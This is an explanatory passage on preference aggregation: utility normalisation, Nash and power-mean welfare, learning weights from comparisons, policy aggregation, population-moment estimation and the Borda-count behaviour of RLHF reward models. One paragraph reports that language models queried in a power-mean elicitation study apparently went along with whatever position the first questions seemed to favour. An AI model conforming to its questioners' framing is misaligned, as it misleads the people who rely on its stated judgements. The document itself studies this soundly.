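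Other critics reject a premise. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the requirement that the group's ranking follow expected utility. If Ann and Bob both want the only ticket to a concert, many people think a coin toss is fairer than handing it to Ann. But under expected utility, a lottery can't rank above both of its possible results. A commenter on the blog post about AI gives a bargaining version of this case. Two parties each want a whole prize, and each would have a 30% chance of winning it in a fight. Awarding it to either one leaves the other worse off than fighting, while a coin toss gives each a 50% chance. A group ranking that both would accept therefore has to place the toss above both of its results.

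Anyone who wants to keep the minimum or the Nash product can also accept the Pareto premise for outcomes that are certain and reject it for lotteries. They can then defend giving Ann and Bob a certain 4 each by arguing that the coin toss is sure to leave one of them with nothing.

Disagreements about probabilities create a further difficulty. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that neither of Harsanyi's theorems extends well from known probabilities to subjective ones. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90% chance of rain and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. They consider a €10 bet that costs each of them €1 to arrange. Each expects to gain €7, so by ex-ante Pareto the group should prefer the bet, yet together they are certain to lose €2. If utility is proportional to money and both people count equally, the bet is bad for the group whatever the probability of rain.

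### Setting the scale by a formula

The most common way to choose the weights is to apply the same formula to everyone. *Range normalisation* rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. *Variance normalisation* divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options, which gives everyone's utilities the same spread. Both methods remove the factor of 4 in Bob's utilities and leave the study and the gym tied.

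With more options the two formulas can disagree. Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing a restaurant:

| | Thai | Pizza | Tapas | Burgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, range | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob, range | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann, variance | 2.38 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob, variance | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |

Range normalisation picks pizza, but variance normalisation picks Thai. Ann cares almost entirely about one restaurant, so her utilities have a smaller spread than Bob's, and dividing by that spread scales them up more. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for variance normalisation in 2013. One advantage is that if someone exaggerates by pushing middling scores to the extremes, she increases the spread of her scores, so the division shrinks them.

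Under both formulas, the result depends on which options are listed. Suppose Ann and Bob add a third use for the spare room, a smoking room, with utility −1 for Ann and 0 for Bob. After range normalisation, Ann's utilities for the study, the gym and the smoking room are 1, 0.5 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 1 and 0. The gym's total is now 1.5 and the study's is 1, because Ann dislikes an option that neither of them would choose. Variance normalisation also ranks the gym first.

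The Nash product needs no common unit, since dividing Bob's utilities by 4 divides every product by 4 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking depends on where each person's zero is set. In the plot-of-land example, the workshop had the highest product. Adding 5 to all of Ines's utilities changes none of her choices, but the products become 540 for the playground, 336 for the workshop and 160 for the garden, so the playground now has the highest.

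Bargaining theory sets each person's zero of utility at what they get if talks fail. This rewards people who can make failure worse for others. Suppose Ann and Bob are splitting €10, get nothing if they can't agree, and have utility proportional to money. Maximizing the Nash product, which multiplies their gains over zero, gives them €5 each. If Bob can credibly threaten to destroy €4 of Ann's savings when talks fail, the product becomes (x + 4)(10 − x), where x is Ann's share. It is largest at x = 3, so Bob gets €7 instead of €5.

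Health economists have tried to measure well-being on a common scale by asking other questions. In the person trade-off method that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe, an outcome scores ¼ if respondents judge that moving four people to it from a neutral state is as good as moving one person from that state to a good outcome that scores 1. But this is already a judgement about a group, and the method assumes that we can add well-being across people, which is the point in question.

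### Learning how a decision maker combines utilities

Someone who makes decisions for a group has to make interpersonal comparisons, at least implicitly, so an analyst can try to learn them from those decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues do this with a weighted version of the power mean,

M(u; w, p) = (w₁u₁^p + … + wₙuₙ^p)^(1/p)

where the weights add up to 1 and the utilities are positive.

Suppose an official weights two people equally and prefers utilities of (4, 4) to (1, 9). The power mean of (4, 4) is 4 for every p. The power mean of (1, 9) increases with p and reaches 4 at p = ½, since ((1 + 3)/2)² = 4. The official's exponent must therefore be below ½, which rules out the sum (p = 1) but not the Nash product (p = 0) or the minimum.

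Pardeshi and colleagues study two tasks. In the first, the official states a welfare value for each action. If the analyst knows the weights, the number of values she needs depends on the range of the utilities but not on the size of the group. In the second, the official only says which of two actions is better. The logarithmic growth mentioned earlier comes from this second task.

The logarithm comes from counting the patterns of answers that the exponents can produce. For any pair of actions and a group of n people, the official's preference can switch at most 2n − 1 times as p increases from minus infinity to infinity. With m pairs, the range of p therefore splits into at most (2n − 1)m + 1 intervals, each with one pattern of answers. There are 2^m possible patterns of m yes-or-no answers, which exceeds the number of intervals once m reaches about 2 log₂(n) + 2, or about 22 pairs for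 a thousand people and 42 for a million. Beyond that point some patterns fit no exponent, so an exponent is no longer guaranteed to fit the data.

If the official gives the wrong answer at random with probability ρ, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². An error rate of 25% makes it 4 times larger, and 40% makes it 25 times larger. Pardeshi and colleagues also consider errors that are more likely when two actions are nearly equally good. They model the probability of each answer as a logistic function of the difference between the logarithms of the two power means, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and estimate the noise level along with p and the weights. All these results guarantee that the learned rule predicts the official's judgements well, but they don't guarantee that the learned p is close to the true exponent.

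Their algorithm tries 71 exponents from −3.5 to 3.5. For each exponent, it starts from n + 1 different points and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. It then keeps the exponent with the smallest error. This takes about 30 minutes for the 18 people in their main experiment. They say a national population of around 100 million could require too much computation to be practical.

The experiment uses data from an American charity that distributes donated food. An earlier project had estimated utility functions for 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. The functions score hundreds of possible recipients on eight features, such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. Pardeshi and colleagues chose an exponent, drew random weights and used them to generate welfare judgements. They then added noise and tested whether the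 algorithm could recover the exponent and weights. With p = 2.72 and stated welfare values, the learned exponent and weights came closer to the true ones as the data grew and the noise fell. With p = −1.62 and comparisons, the learned exponent varied more. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a power mean when one generated the data, but not that anyone at the charity decides by a power mean.

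Because the method starts from individual utilities, its results also depend on their scales. If another analyst records the second person's utilities in units four times as large, the same judgement becomes a preference for (4, 1) over (1, 2.25). That preference is consistent with every finite exponent, so it rules none of them out. Nonlinear changes of scale matter too. If an official adds up the square roots of people's well-being, an analyst who enters well-being will learn p = ½, while one who enters the square roots will learn p = 1.

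If the weights are left unknown and p is not 0, the fitted weights can absorb any error in the units of a person's utilities, because multiplying those utilities by c has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying that person's weight by c^p. The weights can't correct a wrong zero, however. Fitting them also requires far more comparisons, and a large weight may mean either that the official favours someone or that the analyst recorded that person's utilities in a large unit.

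### Searching for the exponent

If the analyst can choose the questions, she can find p by binary search, much as an observer can find one person's utility. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, do this for harms instead of benefits, with known weights and p ≥ 1. At p = 1 the decision maker minimises average harm, and as p grows she gives more priority to whoever suffers most. If the decision maker prefers harms of (5, 5) to (0, 8) with equal weights, p is above about 1.5. The next question can split the remaining range of p.

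Equal steps in p would be a poor way to split them, because going from 1 to 2 changes the rule far more than going from 101 to 102. Becquey and colleagues instead measure the distance between two rules by the largest difference between the harm totals they assign to any outcome. With many equally weighted groups and an exponent known to lie between q and p, the number of questions needed for accuracy ε is proportional to

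log( log(p/q) / ε )

and no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor. Halving ε costs about one more question.

Becquey and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and two versions of Llama, with ε = 0.0001. The search took at most 10 questions on average and never more than 25, but the exponent it returned depended on the starting point. In a disaster-relief scenario, searches that began at p = 1 ended near average harm for all four models, while searches that began at infinity tended to end with more weight on the worst off. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models may be going along with whatever position the first questions seem to favour. A halving search returns an exponent even if no single exponent fits the answers, and it uses too few questions to reveal the poor fit. They could see the problem here only because they ran the search from both ends.

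### Combining rankings of policies

Another response is to combine rankings, which avoids utility scales. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies this to agents who share an environment but have different reward functions. A *policy* specifies the probability of each action in each situation. The policy that maximises the sum of everyone's rewards depends on the scale of each agent's rewards, which behaviour doesn't reveal.

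Alamdari and colleagues score a policy for each agent by the share of all possible policies that the agent likes no better. A policy can choose actions with any probabilities, so there are infinitely many policies, and the share is measured as a volume. They describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The lists of frequencies for all policies form a solid with flat faces, and a policy's score is the fraction of the solid's volume made up of policies the agent likes no better.

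In the spare-room example, a policy is the fraction x of days on which the room is a study. Ann's score is x and Bob's is 1 − x, whether his utility for the gym is 2 or 0.5. Alamdari and colleagues adapt several voting rules to such scores. The Borda rule adds the scores, and here the sum is 1 for every x, so all policies tie. The max-quantile rule maximizes the lowest score, which splits the days equally.

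They prove that some policy always gives every agent a score of at least 1/e, or about 37%. The proof uses the solid's centre of mass, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, and each agent's ranking divides the solid by such a cut. Other rules are harder to compute. In an approval vote, each agent approves every policy whose score reaches some threshold. When the threshold is above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In their experiments, though, standard optimisation software ran each rule in under ten minutes.

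The experiments simulate five warehouses and an inspector who can visit only one at a time. When each of five agents cared about a different warehouse and the size of their penalties varied at random, maximising the sum of rewards almost ignored one agent. The Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 for the sum and 0.02 for max-quantile. But Alamdari and colleagues rescaled each agent's results to a common range before measuring inequality, so the comparison ignores differences in the size of the penalties. That is fair in this simulation, where the sizes are random, but it would be a mistake if one agent really had ten times as much to lose.

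Policy aggregation ignores how much is at stake for each agent. Doubling Ann's losses does not change the result, even if an incident at one warehouse would ruin her and an incident at another would only mildly annoy Bob. The scores also depend on how the modeller lists the actions. Suppose the list includes two kinds of study, one with blue walls and one with white, and neither Ann nor Bob cares about the colour. If the room is a study on a fraction x of days, Ann's score is now x² and Bob's is 1 − x². The max-quantile rule then makes it a study on 71% of days instead of 50%.

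Policy aggregation does not reduce the data needed either, because Alamdari and colleagues assume that the observer has already learned every agent's reward function accurately, except for its scale.

### Direct estimates also need a scale

An observer who estimates average utility directly still needs a common unit for Ann's and Bob's utilities, even though she never writes down a utility function for either of them. An average only makes sense if the quantities in it share a unit, so that unit has to come from her data or her model.

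In the Bradley–Terry model, the noise in people's choices sets the unit of utility. One unit is the gap at which someone picks the better option 73% of the time. If Ann picks the study over the gym 95% of the time, her gap is about 2.9 units. If Bob picks the gym 73% of the time, his gap is 1 unit, and the average favours the study. But if Bob wants the gym as much as Ann wants the study and answers carelessly, the model treats his carelessness as a weak preference.

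This resembles the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 proposal to measure pleasure in the smallest steps a person can notice and count each step equally for everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that a more sensitive person then gains more well-being from the same improvement in circumstances. A person who chooses more consistently has a similar advantage under the Bradley–Terry model.

Other direct methods fix the scale differently. Ge and colleagues give everyone's weight vector the same length, and methods based on market data use money, which counts a euro equally for a rich buyer and a poor one. These choices may be reasonable, but they are still interpersonal comparisons.

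Direct estimation also makes the choice of scale harder to revise. If an analyst later learns that Bob answered carelessly, they can rescale Bob's utility function and add it to Ann's again, but only if they have both functions. An analyst who has only the average can't separate Bob's contribution from Ann's and would need to collect new data.

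## Estimating average utility without estimating anyone's utility

An analyst who wants only the average needs very few answers per person, because errors about different people tend to cancel. Suppose a town is planning a park, and one question to a resident gives an estimate of their gain from it, with a typical error of 10 points. Asking one resident, Ann, t times reduces the error in her estimate to 10/√t, and asking n residents t times each reduces the error in their average to 10/√(nt). With 10,000 residents and one question each, the average is accurate to about 0.1 points, while the estimate for each resident is still off by about 10. Measuring Ann's gain to within about 0.1 points would take 10,000 answers from her.

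For averaging to cancel the errors, they have to be independent and centred on zero. If everyone overstates their gain by 2 points, the average is 2 points too high however many people answer. Yes-or-no answers add to the problem because a resident who gains 0.1 points and one who gains 50 both say yes. The difficult part of estimating average utility directly is finding questions whose answers are accurate on average.

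### What a few answers per person reveal about a population

A few answers per person can reveal more than the group's average. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) imagine a record of whether each of a million people had flu in each of the past five years. They want to know how the yearly chance of catching flu varies across the population, without needing to know each person's chance.

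The obvious method, comparing the share of years in which each person was ill, exaggerates how much people's true chances of flu differ. Even if everyone's true chance is 20%, about a third of people will have had no flu in five years and about 6% will have had it in three or more. Adding more people doesn't help, because each person still has only five years of data.

Pairs of years from the same person can show whether people's chances of flu differ. If the years are independent, someone with a yearly chance p has flu in both of two given years with probability p². The share of such pairs with flu in both years estimates the average of p² over the population. This average equals the square of the average chance (4% here) if everyone has the same chance, and is larger if people differ. Sets of three years give the average of p³, and so on up to p⁵. Statisticians call these averages of powers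 *moments*. Tian and colleagues estimate the first t moments from t observations per person, then search for a distribution that matches them.

The error is the average gap between the true chances and the estimated ones after each set is sorted. With t observations per person, the obvious method has an error proportional to 1/√t, however large the population. Tian and colleagues reduce this to the order of 1/t when the population is large enough. They also prove that no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), because t observations give no information about moments beyond the first t.

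The requirement that the group be "large enough" is demanding. The error bound is π/t plus a term that grows roughly as 3^t/√n, where t is the number of observations per person and n is the number of people. The first term alone falls below the obvious method's worst error only when t reaches about 62, and keeping the second term small would then take more than 10⁵⁹ people. The theorem therefore gives no practical guarantee, although Tian and colleagues report good results on data about elections, sport and the sex ratio of offspring.

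In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) show that a simpler method, choosing the distribution that makes the observed data most probable, also achieves the best possible rate. The problem goes back to the psychologist F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s wanted to use short tests to learn how ability varies across a population. For N people with t observations each, Vinayak and colleagues prove that the error is of order 1/t when t is at most about log N, and of order 1/√(t log N) for larger t, up to about N^(2/9). In that second range, with a million people, the error is smaller than the obvious method's by a factor of only about √(log N), or 3.7, ignoring constants. Extra people therefore greatly improve the estimate of an average but only slightly improve the estimate of a whole distribution. They improve the estimate for any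 one person only if the analyst uses what they reveal about the population to correct it.

An analyst who asks each resident once whether they prefer plan A to plan B learns only the share of answers that favour A, which estimates the average chance that a resident picks A. This isn't average utility, because it leaves out how much each resident would gain or lose.

### The average voter from one comparison each

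Suppose each park plan has a score for play space and a score for quiet. Plan A scores (1, 0) and plan B scores (0.9, 0.5). Of the residents, 60% care only about play space and have weights (1, 0), while 40% care only about quiet and have weights (0, 1). Plan A wins a vote by 60 to 40, but plan B has the higher average utility, 0.74 compared with 0.6. Switching from plan A to plan B would lower each majority member's utility by only 0.1 and raise each minority member's by 0.5.

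Ge and colleagues recover average utility from yes-or-no answers by asking different residents about different trade-offs. If θ is a resident's list of weights and φ is a plan's list of scores, the resident's utility is the weighted sum θ·φ. The average utility across residents is then θ̄·φ, where θ̄ is the average of everyone's weights. Ge and colleagues call θ̄ the average voter, and in this town it is (0.6, 0.4). Anyone who knows θ̄ can calculate the average utility of any plan, including plans no one has drawn up yet.

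A resident's choice between two plans depends only on q, the difference between the plans' scores. The resident prefers the first plan if θ·q is positive. The analyst draws q at random, with every direction equally likely, and asks one resident to compare two plans that differ by q. The analyst records q if the resident prefers the first plan and a vector of zeros otherwise.

Now imagine asking one resident about every direction. They say yes to all directions within 90 degrees of θ, which in two dimensions form a half-circle centred on θ. Each direction slightly to the left of θ has a mirror image slightly to the right, and the resident says yes to both. When the analyst averages the records, the sideways parts cancel, leaving a vector that points along θ:

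average of (answer × q) = c × θ, where the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no

The number c is the same for every resident, because turning θ turns the whole half-circle with it. In two dimensions it is the average of the cosine over the half-circle, counting the other half as zero:

c = (1/2π) ∫ cos a da, from −π/2 to π/2, which equals 1/π

In practice nobody answers a question about every direction. But averaging over directions and then over residents gives the same result as averaging over both at once, so each resident can answer a single random question:

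θ̄ = (1/c) × average of (answer × q) over all residents

In the example, the answers depend only on which quarter of the circle q lies in:

| The first plan has | Who prefers it | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| More play space and more quiet | Everyone | 100% |
| Less play space and more quiet | The quiet group | 40% |
| Less play space and less quiet | No one | 0% |
| More play space and less quiet | The play-space group | 60% |

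Within each quarter, the average size of each entry of q is 2/π. The average record for play space is therefore ¼ × (2/π) × (1 − 0.4 − 0 + 0.6) = 0.6/π, and for quiet it is ¼ × (2/π) × (1 + 0.4 − 0 − 0.6) = 0.4/π. Multiplying by π gives (0.6, 0.4).

With real data, the average also has sampling error. Multiplied by π, a single resident's record is either zero or a vector of length π, and its typical distance from (0.6, 0.4) is about 2.1. Averaging 10,000 records divides this by 100, so the typical error is about 0.02. That is easily small enough for the analyst to tell that plan B is better on average, even though the analyst knows each resident's own direction only to within a half-circle.

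### What the result assumes

The calculation never estimates anyone's weights, but it does assume a lot about them:

- **Utility is a weighted sum of known features.** If quiet is worth more in a park that also has play space, the average weights don't give the average utility.
- **Everyone's weights have length 1.** Suppose the quiet group cared three times as much, with weights of (0, 3). Their answers would be the same, so the estimate would still be (0.6, 0.4) instead of (0.6, 1.2).
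- **The analyst can ask about any trade-off.** For every direction, there must be two outcomes whose features differ in that direction. Ge and colleagues treat producing such pairs as an engineering problem, for instance for a generative model, and leave open what happens when only some directions are available.
- **The people who answer are a random sample, and their questions don't depend on who they are.** If members of the quiet group were half as likely to respond, the estimate would be (0.75, 0.25).
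- **Everyone's answers are equally noisy.** People may make mistakes, but the chance of a mistake must depend on the utility difference in the same way for everyone.

This method compares utility between people by assuming that everyone's weights have length 1, so its result depends on the units of the features. If the analyst doubles every score for quiet, a member of the quiet group still has weights (0, 1) but now gets twice as much utility from the same park. If the features come from a language model, the comparison depends partly on how the model happens to scale them.

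Noise that is the same for everyone is less harmful. Ge and colleagues show that under the Bradley–Terry model the records still average to a multiple of θ, but the multiple, c, is smaller. In two dimensions, if the plans' scores differ by a vector of length 1, c falls from about 0.32 to 0.12, and reaching the same accuracy takes about eight times as many residents. An analyst who doesn't know c can still rank the plans, because an error in c multiplies every plan's estimated average utility by the same number.

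Unequal noise is more serious. If the quiet group answers according to the Bradley–Terry model while the play-space group makes no mistakes, the estimated ratio of play-space weight to quiet weight rises from 1.5 to about 4. Surveying more residents won't correct this, because the error doesn't average out.

### How many people have to answer

For d features, Ge and colleagues prove that the error in θ̄ is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of people asked is proportional to

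(d/ε²) × log(1/δ)

The formula doesn't depend on the population's size, so a country needs no larger sample than a city. If every outcome's feature vector has length at most B, the outcome with the highest estimated average utility has a true average within 2εB of the best outcome's.

When there are many features, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given θ, so an answer about it gives little information about θ, and c shrinks roughly as 1/√d. With 100 features, c is about 0.04, so the analyst has to multiply each record by 25, which also multiplies the noise. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 then takes about 31,000 people, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 3 million.

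These totals are high compared with the halving search for one person's weights, which needs about 660 well-chosen answers for an error of 0.01 with 100 features. In a group of fewer than about 4,700 people, learning everyone's weights one by one would take fewer answers in total than the 3 million that random questions need. The one-comparison method is useful for large populations whose members will each answer very few questions, but not for small groups such as three neighbours sharing a plot of land.

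### Why one answer each can't reveal disagreement

In two imaginary towns, Easton and Weston, everyone answers without random error. Half of Easton's residents have weights (1, 0) and half have weights (−1, 0), because some want play space and others want to avoid the noise of children. In Weston, half have weights (0, 1) and half have weights (0, −1), so they disagree about quiet instead. Residents with opposite weights always give opposite answers, so both towns split 50:50 on every question the analyst asks.

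The average voter's weights are (0, 0) in both towns, so every plan has an average utility of zero. But a plan with scores (1, 0) gives half of Easton a utility of 1 and the other half −1, while everyone in Weston gets 0. A welfare function that penalises inequality has to distinguish the two towns, and one answer per person isn't enough to do that, even with unlimited residents. Ge and colleagues use this example to prove that one comparison per person does not identify the second moment of people's weights.

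Two people with opposite weights together add one yes and one no to every question, whatever their weights are. From one answer per person, we can therefore learn only how much more common each set of weights is than its opposite. This difference is enough to find the average weights, because opposite weights also cancel in the average. One answer per person identifies the odd moments of the distribution of weights (the first, third, fifth and so on) but generally not the even ones.

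The problem doesn't arise in every population. In the town with the 60:40 split, neither group has an opposite, so the surpluses of 60% and 40% account for everyone. One answer from each person would therefore identify the spread of utilities too, at least with unlimited data that fit the model. The analyst could confirm that there are no opposites by seeing that everyone says yes to any plan with more play space and more quiet.

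### What a second answer adds

Asking each resident two questions distinguishes Easton from Weston. One question offers more play space with slightly more quiet, and the other offers more play space with slightly less quiet. Everyone in Easton gives the same answer to both questions, while everyone in Weston answers them differently. Each question on its own still splits each town 50:50, so a dataset can distinguish the towns only if it records which answers came from the same person.

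To turn this into an estimate, the analyst asks each resident about two independent random directions, q and r. If both answers are yes, the analyst records the product of every entry of q with every entry of r, and otherwise records zeros. For a single resident, the questions are independent, so the average of these products is the product of the averages. For two features i and j, this gives

average of θᵢθⱼ = (1/c²) × average of (both yes × qᵢrⱼ)

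These averages are the second moments. Together with θ̄, they determine how much residents differ in the utility they get from any plan. Asking k questions gives the kth moments in the same way.

Two answers per person identify every moment of the distribution of weights, and therefore the whole distribution. The analyst can get any odd moment from single answers by recording a suitable function of q instead of q itself. For even moments, the analyst can split the even power into two odd ones, as in θ₁⁴ = θ₁ × θ₁³. One answer then stands in for θ₁ and the other for θ₁³, and the average of their product across people is the fourth moment.

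This can be extremely expensive in people. Leaving out constant factors and logarithms, Ge and colleagues prove that these sample sizes are sufficient:

| Quantity | Comparisons per person | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Average weights | 1 | d/ε² |
| Second moments | 2 | d/ε² |
| kth moments | k | k(2π)^k × d^(k/2)/ε², with k/2 rounded up |
| kth moments | 2 | k(d + 1)^(3k+2)/ε² |

Estimating the second moments rather than the average requires one more answer per person and a larger constant, but the number of people needed grows with d in the same way. For fourth moments with 100 features, however, the bound on the number of people includes a factor of 100² (10,000) with four answers each, and 101¹⁴ (about 10²⁸) with two. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need far fewer people, but for now the two-answer theorem for the whole distribution establishes only identification.

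A single answer can also be enough if the question asks about strength of preference. In a *graded comparison*, a resident says yes only if they prefer the first plan by more than some threshold τ. Residents with opposite preferences no longer have to give opposite answers, because both can say no. With a threshold of 0.5 and a plan that adds one unit of play space, half of Easton's residents say yes and nobody in Weston does.

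Ge and colleagues prove that graded comparisons identify the whole distribution for almost every threshold between 0 and 1, and the first two moments for every threshold in that range. Some thresholds don't identify the whole distribution. In two dimensions, for example, a threshold of exactly 0.5 gives no third-order information beyond what the average already shows. Near such thresholds, the estimate depends on dividing by a number close to zero, and Ge and colleagues give no sample size for this method. The method also requires control over both the size and the direction of the difference between two plans. And everyone has to mean the same thing by "strongly prefer", which seems doubtful for survey respondents.

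### Welfare functions that care about inequality

The simplest welfare function of this kind subtracts a penalty for unequal utilities:

W(φ) = average utility − α × standard deviation of utility

Here α sets how much inequality matters. The first two moments determine W, so two comparisons per person are enough. But small errors in the variance can become large errors in the standard deviation when the true spread is close to zero. Under Ge and colleagues' bound, halving the error in W takes 16 times as many people, compared with 4 times as many for average utility alone.

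For a large population, the Nash product becomes the average of log u. No finite number of moments determines this average exactly, but Ge and colleagues approximate the logarithm by a polynomial of degree k, whose average depends only on the first k moments. If the highest utility is at most r times the lowest, the error from this approximation is at most

(√r − 1)/(k + 1) × (1 − 2/(√r + 1))^k

If utilities differ by a factor of at most 4, using two moments gives an error of at most 0.037, or about 4% of the geometric mean. If they differ by a factor of up to 100, using ten moments can still leave an error of about 12%. The practical estimator would need ten comparisons per person to estimate ten moments. Sampling error would add to these errors.

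In Ge and colleagues' model, one comparison from each person identifies the whole distribution of weights whenever Nash welfare is defined for an outcome. The logarithm in Nash welfare requires everyone's utility from that outcome to be positive, and two people with opposite weights can't both get positive utility from the same outcome. The population therefore contains no opposites, which makes one comparison each enough for identification. Ge and colleagues conclude that one comparison each can't generally support Nash welfare, but the obstacle in these cases is the number of people needed to estimate the distribution, which identification doesn't limit.

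The minimum is even harder to estimate. If a plan would ruin one resident in a million, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of missing everyone it would ruin. Knowing the first few moments very accurately wouldn't help either, since one person in a million barely affects those moments.

Another goal is to choose a small set of outcomes so that everyone can use their favourite, such as three small parks instead of one large one. Average weights aren't enough to identify the best set, because several similar parks that suit the average voter may serve everyone else poorly. The theorem for this case needs on the order of 2Bd/ε moments. With 100 features and an error of a tenth of B, that is about 2,000 moments, so the theorem offers little practical help.

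### Learning for groups of similar people

When each person can have a different outcome, an average for the whole population ignores too many of their differences, but there may still be too few answers to learn each person's utility. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, test a compromise called PREC, which sorts users into a few groups and learns one reward function per group. It is meant for devices such as powered exoskeletons, whose manufacturers may have to validate every version of the control software and can't do this for thousands of personal versions.

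Their experiments use four simulated walking robots and 30 simulated users. Each user's utility is a weighted sum of three qualities of movement, such as stability, energy efficiency and regular steps. The user labels a short clip "good" if its score is above 0.5 and "bad" otherwise. In the main comparison, each user labels 50 clips for two of the robots and 100 for the other two, and the experiment runs with three random seeds.

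PREC first trains a neural network on everyone's clips, without the labels, to predict how the robot will move next. This network provides features for the reward functions. PREC then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward function best predicts their labels and refitting each group's reward function to its members' labels. Labels from people outside the group also count, with a weight of 5%, so that a small group's reward function doesn't overfit. Finally, PREC trains the robot to walk in one way for each group.

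With three or five groups, PREC generally did better than a single reward function for everyone, a separate one for each user, and three earlier methods. This was true for average utility, the geometric mean, and the average among the worst-off 30% of users. It remained largely true when Kim and colleagues added noise that changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

Their test of the grouping step shows why estimating individuals first can go wrong. One alternative fitted a model to each user's 50 labels and then grouped users with similar models. With five groups, it scored 0.12 and PREC scored 0.54 on a measure of how well the groups separate users with different true preferences, where 1 is the maximum. PREC even outscored two methods that were given the three qualities behind the labels, the better of which scored 0.27. Errors in the individual models carried over into the groups, while PREC could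 use each group's pooled labels to correct its assignments.

PREC's advantage depends on how many labels each user gives. Kim and colleagues varied this number for one robot, a one-legged hopper. With 10 to 50 labels per user, PREC did much better than both a single reward function and separate ones. With 500, separate reward functions gave the highest average utility and the highest geometric mean.

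A simple calculation shows why the order reverses. Suppose one label estimates a user's utility with an error variance of σ², and the user's true utility differs from the group average by b. With m labels from each of g users, the expected squared errors for that user are roughly

- separate estimate: σ²/m
- group estimate: σ²/(mg) + b²

More labels from the user reduce the separate estimate's error towards zero, but they can't remove b² from the pooled estimate's error. If σ² is 100, b² is 1 and the group has six members, the separate estimate becomes more accurate than the pooled one at about 83 labels per user. This takes more labels when the group's members are more alike.

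The experiment is weaker evidence about real users because its computer-generated users share the same three qualities, utility scale and threshold for "good", which avoids the problem of comparing utilities between people. Kim and colleagues have not tested the method with human preferences or physical robots yet. Pooling labels may also not explain the whole gain. For the hopper, replacing the network trained on everyone's clips lowered PREC's average utility from 0.766 to 0.643, so better features account for part of its performance. PREC also needs a record of which labels came from the same user, and if each user gave only one label, it would have almost no basis for grouping users.

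## When pooled comparisons give the wrong answer

An analyst who pools one comparison from each person can end up choosing the option with the lower average utility. Suppose 70% of a group prefer option A to option B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer B by 3 units. Average utility favours B by 0.2, because 0.3 × 3 is 0.9 and 0.7 × 1 is only 0.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone in the majority picks A 73.1% of the time and someone in the minority picks it 4.7% of the time. The share of comparisons that A wins is therefore

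0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

A wins 52.6% of the comparisons, and asking more people won't change that.

The error arises because choice probabilities compress large differences in utility. A preference of 1 unit moves someone's chance of picking A 23.1 percentage points away from 50%. A preference of 3 units moves it 45.3 points, less than twice as far. The majority therefore adds 16.2 points to A's share, and the minority subtracts only 13.6. No preference can move the chance by more than 50 points, so a stronger minority preference would lower A's share only slightly more. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that the loss has no limit. Even if each member of the minority preferred the alternative by a thousand units, A would still win 51.2% of the comparisons.

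More noise would help the pooled comparisons give the right answer. The logistic function is almost straight near zero, so if everyone's answers were ten times as noisy, each person's probability of choosing B would be almost linear in their utility difference, and B would win 50.5% of the comparisons. But the analyst would then need about 29,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing B ahead.

In a second hypothetical group, everyone prefers A by 0.104 units. A again wins 52.6% of the comparisons, but here it also has the higher average utility. Nobody can tell the two groups apart from one answer per person, however large the groups are. Halpern and colleagues point out that such pairs of groups exist for every noise model in which choice probabilities don't rise linearly with the utility difference.

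### Borda count

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They collect people's comparisons of answers, fit a single Bradley–Terry score to all of them, and train the model to give answers with higher scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree, this score ranks the answers by *Borda count*.

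Borda count is a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the options and gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. With pooled comparisons, an option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other options:

BC(a) = average over all options b of P(a beats b)

The fitted scores follow this order because, at the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. Otherwise, raising or lowering that option's score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so an option that wins more often gets a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets predicted and observed win rates equal to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

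Borda count can differ from average utility even when most people prefer the option with the higher average. Suppose there are three options and everyone answers without noise:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 55% of people | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility for 45% of people | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average utility | 5.5 | 2.45 | 0.45 |
| Borda count | 55% | 72.5% | 22.5% |

A has the highest average utility and beats each of the others by 55 to 45. B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. If the analyst removed C, A would come first. This is a practical problem for language models, which can produce many near-copies of a poor answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, Procaccia and co-authors proved in 2025 that near-copies can change the fitted scores, and proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. The weights depend on how the analyst measures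 resemblance.

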